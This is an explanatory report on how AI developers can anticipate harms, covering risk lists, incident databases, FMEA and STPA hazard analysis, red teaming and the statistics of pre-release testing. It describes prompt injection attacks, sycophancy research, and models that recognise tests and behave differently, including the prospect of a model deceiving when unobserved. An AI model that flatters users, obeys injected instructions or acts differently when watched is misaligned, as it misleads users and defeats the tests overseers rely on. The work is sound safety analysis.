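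The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, often in text copied from other cards. After removing duplicates, the team had 2,863 risks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort these risks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database into the MIT repository's seven domains. The repository, then at an earlier version, contained 967 risks that people had already sorted by hand. On those risks, GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels 83% of the time.

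| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The other two domains are the ones developers write about most, and they made up just over half of the incidents. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of developers' mentions and 27% of incidents. Failures of the AI system itself made up 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents.

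Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. That seems right for developers and malicious use, but it is harder to accept for researchers, because their 17% isn't far below the 22% of incidents.

These percentages show how much attention each harm received, but not who knew about it. The developers' column counts duplicates, so a warning about bias that a thousand developers copied from a popular model's card counts a thousand times and lowers the share of every other harm. One clear description is also enough to make a harm known. Model cards rarely mention fraud, but Weidinger and colleagues had listed it in 2021, and any developer could have read about it there.

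Socioeconomic harm, by contrast, makes up 18% of the risks researchers identify but 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues regard this as forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because a harm that researchers had exaggerated would also be rare in the news.

Many of the developers' entries are too vague to use. One card lists "generates confusion" as a risk, and a card for a video model lists "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to fraud, political deception, sexual abuse or nothing harmful. With thousands of risks on record, people judging a developer after a failure can almost always find an entry that loosely fits it. It is fairer to ask whether the entry was specific enough for a competent developer to design a test around it. The 2021 entry on false legal information was specific enough,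 since a developer can ask a model for cases and look them up.

Developers' reporting may also be getting worse. The share of model cards with a section on risks fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024, perhaps because more people were publishing adapted versions of existing models. Hugging Face hosts hobbyists as well as companies, so these figures are weak evidence about the largest developers, some of which publish long safety reports.

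### What incident records miss

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied reports of 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. For each incident, drawn from one of two databases, they recorded what the harm was, who suffered it and what had gone wrong, allowing more than one cause. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents (40%), and much of it involved deepfakes, realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. In 80 incidents, someone used AI where other people expected human work. In 56, the system presented false information as fact.

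Most of the harm fell on people who were not using the system, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual video. A developer that checks only whether its model gives users good answers will miss harms like this. Other harms require two things to go wrong, as when a model made up legal cases and a lawyer submitted them to a court without checking them.

Li and colleagues found only six incidents in which the developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use of its system. This is weak evidence that developers foresee most uses, because public reports rarely show what a developer considered beforehand. When the reports did not establish whether anyone had suffered harm, the researchers assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision was a mistake.

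Incident records share the bias of the press reports they draw on and also depend on what the databases' editors look for. At least 15 of the 148 entries in Atherton's roundup concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Reports of fake election videos there had prompted Atherton to search through past local news. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Li and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to publish problems they find in their own testing, and that people who use AI at work without permission tend to hide it.

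The most serious gap is in slow harms. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, which excludes damage that builds up over months. Hoffmann's examples of such damage include the effects of AI companions on human relationships and students' overreliance on AI. Among the 499 incidents, overreliance and addiction each appear once. Yet *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public guide to the repository, includes emotional dependence in one of its 24 subdomains. A developer of companion chatbots that consulted only the incident records could have concluded that dependence was hardly a problem.

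### Six harms with an early research record

For some harms, developers can consult studies that measured the problem as well as lists of harms. The six harms below have all since appeared in widely used products. Some of the studies examined products already on sale, so only later developers could have used them before release.

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) found that models given a short biography of an imaginary user tended to answer questions in line with that user's likely views. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found the same tendency in five leading assistants and traced part of it to training. People who rate a model's answers sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct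 one, and reinforcement learning then rewards the flattery. Developers therefore had reason to expect sycophancy well before April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), published later that year, found that sycophancy was still common across 11 models.

The best-known early study of unequal error rates is *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They reported errors separately by skin tone and gender because an overall accuracy score would have hidden these differences. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, found similar disparities in AI that reads chest X-rays. Atherton's roundup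 includes two people whom police reportedly arrested after false facial recognition matches. These cases show how badly a single error can hurt someone, but not whether errors are more common in some groups.

On invented facts, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The larger models generally did worse. This is strong evidence that models repeat falsehoods, but the study didn't test whether they make up court cases. The entry in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy was a closer warning of that problem, although it included no measurements.

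In *prompt injection*, someone places instructions in text that an AI system will read, and the system follows them instead of doing its job. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Fábio Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) measured how well this worked on GPT-3. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could hide the instructions in a web page and wait for the system to read it. This made prompt injection much more serious for agents, which constantly read outside material and can act on it.

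In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), Ajder, Patrini and colleagues reported that nearly all the deepfake videos they could find online were pornographic. Years later, companies released mainstream image generators, and some people used them in the same way. Hoffmann found dozens of incidents of non-consensual sexual imagery in the AI Incident Database, overwhelmingly affecting women and girls.

Evidence on emotional dependence is weaker. *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed Reddit posts about Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users felt that the chatbot had needs they had to look after. People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are not typical users, so the study shows that dependence occurs but not how common it is. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment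 that randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation but let them choose how much to use the chatbot. The link it found between heavy use and loneliness could therefore run in either direction.

| Harm | Early study | What it measured | Evidence from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022 | The largest models matched the user's view on over 90% of questions about philosophy and language technology | Cheng and colleagues, 2025: models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did |
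| Unequal error rates | Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018 | Error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men | Yang and colleagues, 2025: AI missed disease more often in marginalised groups, especially Black women |
| Invented facts and citations | Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021 | The best model answered 58% of questions truthfully, against 94% for people | Atherton, 2026: 19 new entries on errors in formal records, many involving invented citations or quotations |
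| Prompt injection | Fábio Perez and Ribeiro, 2022 | How often inserted text made GPT-3 abandon its task or reveal its instructions | Atherton, 2026: a message in Morse code reportedly got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens |
| Sexual imagery of real people without consent | Ajder and colleagues, 2019 | 96% of 14,678 deepfake videos were pornographic | Atherton, 2026: 12 new entries, including a man accused of publishing hundreds of albums |
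| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Laestadius and colleagues, 2022 | Mental health experiences in 582 posts about Replika | Fang and colleagues, 2025: among 981 people, heavier use went with more loneliness and dependence |

### What a listed harm leaves open

A clear entry in any of these sources identifies a kind of failure. Once it is published, developers have a reason to test for that failure and little excuse for not having thought of it. For example, the company planning the legal assistant knows that its product may invent cases.

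*TruthfulQA* and the incident records don't show how often a current model searching a database of real cases would give incorrect citations. The 58% in *TruthfulQA* came from 2021 models answering questions that the researchers had chosen to mislead them, and the current model should do far better. The incident records omit filings in which every citation was correct, because nobody reports those.

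Severity is also hard to look up. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two expert reviewers read the same reports of ten incidents and, following the same instructions, rated the severity of ten types of harm in each. Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure, but the experts differed substantially about harms that had already happened, so a developer probably can't rely on a list to determine how severe a future harm would be.

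Errors can become more severe as they become rarer. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on the more accurate model. Suppose lawyers check 99% of the citations from a tool that is wrong half the time, but 10% of those from a tool that is wrong 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 citations, the first tool produces 500 false ones, of which 5 get past the lawyers. The second produces 10 false ones, of which 9 get past them.

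The result therefore depends on the setting. A firm where a second lawyer looks up every case before filing would catch nearly all of these errors, while someone representing themselves in court might catch none. Software that suggests risks can lengthen the company's list, but the company has to study its own product and the people who will use it to learn which errors will reach a judge.

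## Working out how a particular system could fail

A developer can learn from published lists of harms that AI agents sometimes invent facts or obey instructions planted by strangers. To work out which step of its own product could go wrong, and who would suffer, the developer needs a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a particular system could cause harm in its setting.

Engineers have long worked out how aircraft and nuclear power plants could fail. Two of their best-known methods are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, and the much newer system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). AI developers have been slow to take them up. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reported that it was unclear whether anyone had yet used either method on AI in practice.

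Suppose an online shop wants a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent finds the order, applies the shop's returns policy, sends a refund through the payment system and tells the customer what it has done. Staff must approve any refund above $200. The shop, failures and scores in this example are invented, but the steps are those used in the real methods.

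### Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the parts of a system or the steps of a process and asks how each could go wrong. Each answer is a failure mode. The team writes down its cause and effect, along with any existing check that might catch it. They then score the failure mode from 1 to 10 on how severe its effect is, how likely it is, and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and the team usually deals with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

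| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message | Agent obeys instructions hidden in a forwarded email | Shop pays a refund it doesn't owe | 5 | 4 | 6 | 120 |
| Find the order | Agent opens another customer's order | A stranger learns what someone bought | 8 | 2 | 5 | 80 |
| Apply the policy | Agent uses last year's return deadline | Customer doesn't get money the shop owes | 5 | 6 | 8 | 240 |
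| Send the refund | Payment system responds slowly, so the agent tries again | Shop pays twice | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| Tell the customer | Agent confirms a refund that didn't go through | Customer waits for money that isn't coming | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

The outdated deadline comes first, mainly because it is hard to notice. Customers who receive a polite refusal may give up, whereas a double payment shows up in the accounts.

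The priority numbers look more precise than they are. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that the scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. Multiplying also gives odd results, because raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points when likelihood and difficulty of detection are both 8, while raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 when likelihood is 3 and difficulty of detection is still 8.

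This can push the worst failures down the list. In the shop's table, the privacy breach has the highest severity but comes fourth out of five. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found a more serious case at a UK cancer centre. The highest priority number, 400, was for coaching patients' breathing when they didn't need it. Treating the wrong patient scored 40 and wasn't in the top ten, because the team thought it unlikely and easy to catch. It came near the top when the failures were ranked by severity first. A team using FMEA should look at the severity column on its own before deciding what to fix.

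### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA starts from the observation that a system can cause an accident even though every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the engines on touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

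The team first asks who has a stake in the system and what they value, then restates each value as a possible loss. The shop's customers could lose money or privacy, and the shop could lose money or its reputation.

The next step is to list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. For the shop, these include paying a refund that nobody is owed, failing to pay one that is owed, and showing one customer's order to another. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming individual parts at this stage, because a team that starts with "the model misreads the policy" may overlook other routes to the same hazard. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the shop must pay each refund only once".

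The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. The policy team writes the rules for the agent, and the agent sends instructions to the payment system. The payment system pays refunds overnight and then updates the order record, which the agent reads.

For each instruction in the diagram, the team looks for *unsafe control actions*. An instruction can be unsafe because someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.

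| What goes wrong | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Acting when it is wrong to act | Agent issues a refund while an earlier refund for the same item is pending |
| Not acting | Agent refuses a refund for a parcel that never arrived, because the courier marked it as delivered |
| Acting too early | Agent issues a refund before the warehouse has opened the returned box |
| Acting too late | Policy team sends the holiday returns rules after the holiday sale has begun |
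| Stopping too soon | Agent refunds one item out of three and closes the case |

Finally, the team works out causal scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. In the case of the pending refund, a customer asks for a refund in the morning and the agent issues it. That afternoon the customer, unsure whether it worked, opens a new chat and asks again. The agent checks the order record, as its instructions require, but finds no refund because the payment system won't run until night, so it issues a second one.

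The agent followed its instructions, the payment system ran on schedule and the record correctly listed completed refunds. Since no step failed, an FMEA that lists how each step can fail will probably miss the pending-refund problem. The FMEA table does include a double payment, but one caused by a slow response. Stopping the agent from retrying would prevent that double payment but wouldn't fix the pending-refund problem.

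### From a scenario to a rule

The shop could tell the agent to watch for pending refunds, but a language model doesn't always follow its instructions. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning the results of STPA into rules that separate software enforces each time the agent tries to use a tool.

One example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room. It then emails the user's colleagues and mentions the appointment. There is no attacker, and each tool works as it should. The harm comes from the agent passing information from the calendar to the email tool.

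Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four groups: actions to block, actions to require, actions to allow freely, and actions that need a person's approval. The refund shop could block a second refund for any item with one pending, require a message to the customer after every refund, allow small refunds once the warehouse has checked the goods, and send large ones to staff for approval.

A program tested the idea on a mathematical model of a calendar agent by searching every possible sequence of actions up to a set length. It quickly found privacy leaks when the model lacked the rules, and found none when the rules were included. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and block the leaks they describe. It doesn't show that a working agent would label private information correctly, which the rules depend on.

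### Where AI strains the methods

Engineers can check the shop's payment system against a written specification, but they have none for the language model. Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the specification of a machine learning system is implicit in its training data and objective, so engineers have nothing explicit to check its behaviour against.

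This is a bigger problem for FMEA, because a team can't easily say that a part has failed without saying what it should have done. The team can get round this by treating the model as a single part and specifying its job in the product, such as "refuse refunds after 30 days". That is why every row in the shop's table describes something the agent does for a customer rather than something inside the model. STPA avoids some of this problem by starting with losses.

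In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both FMEA and STPA on an AI image generator. They analysed three stages: how developers prepare the training data, how developers combine the model with safety filters, and how a filmmaker might use the product. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. In total, FMEA produced 47 failure modes and STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions, though neither list was meant to be complete.

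The two methods found many of the same problems. Both showed, for example, that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. But STPA also found problems between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements too late for another to use them. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA has found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. However, they are promoting their own method, and the image-generator study gives it more modest support.

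Applying STPA to AI has its own difficulties. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, found that an AI system's place in the control structure can change. For example, a hospital warning system advises doctors, but if the hospital requires them to act on its alarms, the system is in effect directing them. They also found that retraining, updates and new uses can outpace the safeguards, a problem analysts don't usually face with machines whose abilities are fixed. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that STPA's steps need reinterpreting for systems that learn by reinforcement, because their behaviour comes from training rather than from parts that engineers designed.

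STPA also doesn't estimate likelihood, so a team that completes it learns more about what kinds of failure to expect but not how often they will happen. FMEA does include a likelihood score, but it is usually a guess.

### Do the predicted failures happen?

The best evidence on how well teams predict failures comes from hospitals, where researchers can compare a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) with the incidents staff report. Shebl and colleagues asked two teams to analyse the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' records, 13 were of kinds the teams had listed. Seven of the nine they missed involved doses that staff had failed to give, which was the most commonly reported problem.

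The likelihood scores were also poor. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Unreported incidents may explain some of that gap.

At the cancer centre, the FMEA covered 25 of 38 incidents over two years. Most of the other 13 were delays and scheduling problems. The analysis took about 30 hours of staff time, so a team can do useful work fairly quickly, but it should expect to miss many possible failures.

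Both comparisons probably overstate how well the method works. The incidents occurred before or around the time of the analysis, in services that were already running, so team members may have remembered some of them. A developer analysing a new AI product has no such experience, so it can't assume that its own list would cover 60% of the incidents that occur.

### Red teams and affected people

Red teaming is a more direct way to find failures, and the analysts can add each successful attack to their list. A red team working on the refund agent might send it emails containing hidden instructions, or ask for five refunds of $190 because a single refund of $950 would need approval. If the agent agrees, the shop has learned that its approval limit applies to each refund separately, a weakness that neither table lists. The general lesson that people can get round the limit by splitting a claim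 is more useful than the particular attack, because blocking only the testers' exact wording would leave the weakness in place.

A red team's success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers will meet a failure, because the testers choose requests they expect to make the agent fail. An agent that the testers fail to break may still be unsafe. Doshi and colleagues note that a persistent attacker can adapt to the defences and may need only one success.

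The shop should also have some testers act as honest, confused customers. One of them might open a second chat and discover the pending-refund problem. But if the test version pays refunds instantly instead of overnight, the problem will not appear until launch.

People who will use the system, or live with its results, can point out losses that developers overlook. For the image-generator study, Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such systems. The artists stressed creativity and access to artistic tools, among other values, while the developers stressed neither. The STPA included the possible loss of each. The refund shop might ask its warehouse staff how long inspections take, and its call-centre staff why customers write in twice.

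Shebl and colleagues sent their FMEA to 56 healthcare workers who had not taken part in it, and only three replied. One of the three immediately named missing failures, including not checking for allergies. Even a few outside reviewers can be worth consulting, but sending them a finished document and waiting for comments is a poor way to do it.

### Software that suggests risks

Several tools use language models or past incidents to help developers think of failures. AHA! generates examples of how a planned system might harm different groups of people. While a developer writes a prompt (the instructions for a language model), Farsight retrieves reports of similar incidents and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit.

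In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) built a tool that drafts a risk report for a given AI model. It draws on 649 real incidents and 2,672 model cards with distinct risk sections, and matches the risks to particular uses. In a first study, 50 developers assessed a model for use in hiring, and 74% preferred the tool's report to an ordinary model card. In a second, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for media work. With the tool's reports, participants justified their choices better and decided more cautiously.

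*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that recommends past incidents that may hold lessons for a new product. The tool compares products and incidents by features such as the technology, industry and users, and by the wording of their descriptions. For a digital wallet, it recommended a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The two products have little in common, but both hold sensitive data.

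Tang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare RiskLens's recommendations with those of a simpler tool that matches only the text. GPT-4o preferred RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%), and 85% of the time for 150 products from a later period. However, GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train RiskLens, so the results partly show that RiskLens had learned GPT-4o's preferences. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is reassuring, though not an independent check.

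In a separate study, 21 people with AI experience planned a risk assessment, used RiskLens and then revised their plans. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures. The study had no control group, so they might have improved their plans just as much by spending more time thinking.

Neither team tested whether its tool predicts failures that later occur. RiskLens was tested on later products, but the test measured whether the suggested incidents seemed relevant, not whether those products went on to fail in similar ways. A test of prediction would run the tool on products at launch, using only incidents known by then, and count how many later failures were among its suggestions. Because a tool could catch every failure by listing every conceivable harm, the test would also have to count the suggested failures that never occurred.

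Tools that use a language model to carry out hazard analyses also need checking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such software. The dangers it identifies include the tool emailing its report while errors remain unresolved, and altered system descriptions steering the analysis. A shop that relied on such a report might believe that someone had already checked it.

### How the work goes wrong

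A hazard analysis can look thorough and still be useless if its entries are as generic as those that developers copy between model cards. One way to spot generic entries is to swap in another product's name. If an entry still makes sense, the team hasn't yet thought about how its own system could fail.

Even a specific risk may have nobody responsible for it. The policy team writes the shop's return deadline, engineers give it to the agent and call-centre staff hear the complaints, so each group can reasonably assume that another is checking the agent's deadline. A blank space beside the risk, or the words "all teams", may mean that nobody is. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a clinic that made a safety officer with FMEA training responsible for assessing new incident reports against its risk assessment. The shop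 could similarly make one person responsible for confirming that the agent has the current deadline.

Teams also tend to assign the risk to a human reviewer and consider it dealt with. Kroll and Berzins warn that people who supervise automated systems are often ineffective, because they come to depend on the system, tire of alarms and lose their skills through lack of practice. If the shop's staff approve nearly every large refund within seconds, the approval step probably gives little protection.

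Some analyses cover only malicious users. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 cases in the AI Incident Database in 2021 and found some malicious intent in only eight. The share was much higher in Li and colleagues' later study of generative AI, but still under half. Of the ten failures in the shop's two tables, only the hidden instructions require an attacker. If every scenario in an analysis starts with someone trying to cheat the system, the team has probably missed failures that occur when customers use it honestly.

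Identifying a possible failure does little good if nobody tests for it. Leveson and Thomas recommend using causal scenarios to write test cases. For the pending refund, a tester would request the same refund twice before the overnight run and check that the agent pays only once. Any serious entry on the shop's list that has no matching test or design change hasn't affected the product.

The list also needs revising whenever the shop changes the model, the policy or the agent's powers. If the agent is allowed to change delivery addresses, for example, someone who talks their way into another customer's account could redirect a parcel as well as claim a refund. The list should also be revised after new incidents. After comparing their analysis with the centre's incident reports, Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes that their team had missed.

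## What tests before release can and cannot show

A hazard analysis gives a developer a list of failures to test for. Suppose the online shop has fixed the pending-refund problem and run its agent through 3,000 simulated customer conversations, and the agent has paid no refunds that it shouldn't have. The shop can't conclude that the agent will never pay one, but it can work out how high the failure rate could still be.

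### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agent fails in any one conversation. If the conversations are independent of one another, the chance that it gets through n of them without failing is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is the one for which

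(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n independent trials with no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate, in ten million conversations |
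|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% (one in ten million) | 1 |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a shop with 300 customer conversations a day would give about one wrong refund every three days, which it can probably afford. The developer of an assistant that handles ten million conversations a day could also find no failures in the same test and still face 10,000 a day after release.

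The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The rule also depends heavily on the trials being independent. If the shop wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each of them 30 times, its 3,000 conversations may give little more information than 100 would. In the worst case, the limit rises from 0.1% to 3%.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Engineers had this problem with aircraft software long before today's AI assistants existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, between failures. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still wait an average of 114 years to see one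 fail.

Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on any given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

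Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so fixing them brings large gains, and the faults that remain are rarer and harder to find. In one military control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the software for a long time without a failure. A developer that changes its model after a test therefore can't simply count the old version's failure-free trials as evidence about the new one.

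AI developers can test much faster than aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of short conversations at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that, for a system that receives only one input a day, tests lasting a tenth of a second each would cut the testing time needed from 1.1 million years to about 1.3 years. A large AI company could probably run thirty million test conversations.

Judging the results is harder. A person who spent one minute on each of 30 million conversations would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. An automatic grader is much faster but makes mistakes. If it misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. If it wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, it will raise about 30,000 false alarms. At a true failure rate of one in ten million, the 30 million conversations would contain only about three real failures.

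Most AI failures are much less serious than a plane crash, so few AI products need failure rates as low as aviation's. But the acceptable rate depends on the number of uses as well as the severity of failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. This leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which implies about 100 million flying hours in total. An assistant that has ten million conversations a day reaches 100 million in ten days.

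### Tests that don't resemble real use

The rule of three applies only to conversations like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini likewise say that test cases for ordinary software must be statistically representative of real use. They note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody at the time knew how to use tests in one environment to calculate a program's reliability in another.

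Distribution shift can make a good test result badly misleading. Suppose the refund agent fails in 10% of conversations that include a forwarded email and in no others. If one test conversation in 1,000 includes a forwarded email, the failure rate in the test is 0.01%, and the shop has about a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 conversations. But if 5% of real conversations include a forwarded email, the agent will fail in 0.5% of all real conversations, five times the limit the shop calculated.

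More tests of the same sort wouldn't help much. A million conversations would give the shop a precise estimate of 0.01%, which is still 50 times too low. Testing forwarded emails separately would work better, since 30 such conversations would have a 96% chance of revealing the problem. But someone has to think of forwarded emails first, which is one reason to do the hazard analysis before the testing.

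Developers also often choose test prompts because they are hard. As with red teaming, the resulting failure rate is usually much higher than in ordinary use, and converting one rate into the other requires knowing how often real users write such prompts.

A test's difficulty may also have little to do with the ability it is supposed to measure. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a common trick, combining many easy problems into one question. A model that gets each of ten simple additions right 98% of the time will get all ten right only 82% of the time, if its errors are independent. Testers who see only the 82% will underestimate how well it adds. Offering multiple-choice answers or reusing questions that resemble the model's training data leads testers to overestimate its ability.

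Testing a new model on prompts that an earlier model failed on can also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose the old model fails about half the time on each of a large set of prompts. The developer runs each prompt once and keeps those that produced a failure, so the old model's recorded failure rate on the kept prompts is 100%. If the new model then fails on half of them, it looks much better, but the old model would probably also fail on about half if the developer ran it again. A fair comparison needs fresh runs of both models on the kept prompts.

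### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. This can make test results too optimistic, if the model follows rules more carefully when it suspects a test, or too pessimistic, if it breaks rules because it can tell that nothing in the simulation is real.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

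The researchers summarised the results with AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test record has a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on records of agents at work, but it used different records, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

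Small differences between models mean little, because the method affects the scores. For example, all the models tended to rate conversations written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use. In one experiment, which model had written the real conversations explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Questions that worked well for one model worked poorly for others.

A high score shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result. A low score would be more reassuring, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked probably can't at other times either. But that assumes the model answers honestly, which Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues did not test.

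Some evidence suggests that models notice they are being tested without being prompted to consider it, and that this can affect the results. According to the same paper, Anthropic found that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Several teams have also changed how models behave in safety tests by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model wrote about being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

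The rule of three shows roughly how much this could weaken a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test conversations and always behaves well in those. Of 3,000 clean trials, only the 600 it did not recognise provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If it recognises every test, a clean result provides no evidence about its behaviour in real use, however many trials the developer runs.

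A model's ability to recognise tests probably matters more for some failures than for others. If a model misreads a shop's returns policy because the policy is confusing, it will most likely misread it in a test too. It is much harder to catch a model that would deceive a user when it expects nobody to check. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulations.

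### Predicting which tasks will fail

Even with an accurate failure rate, a user can't tell which tasks to keep away from an AI system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends building a second model for this purpose, which can be called a *validity predictor*. It takes in facts about the task and its setting, and estimates the chance that the main system will succeed. Because it doesn't have to do the task, it can do this before the main system acts.

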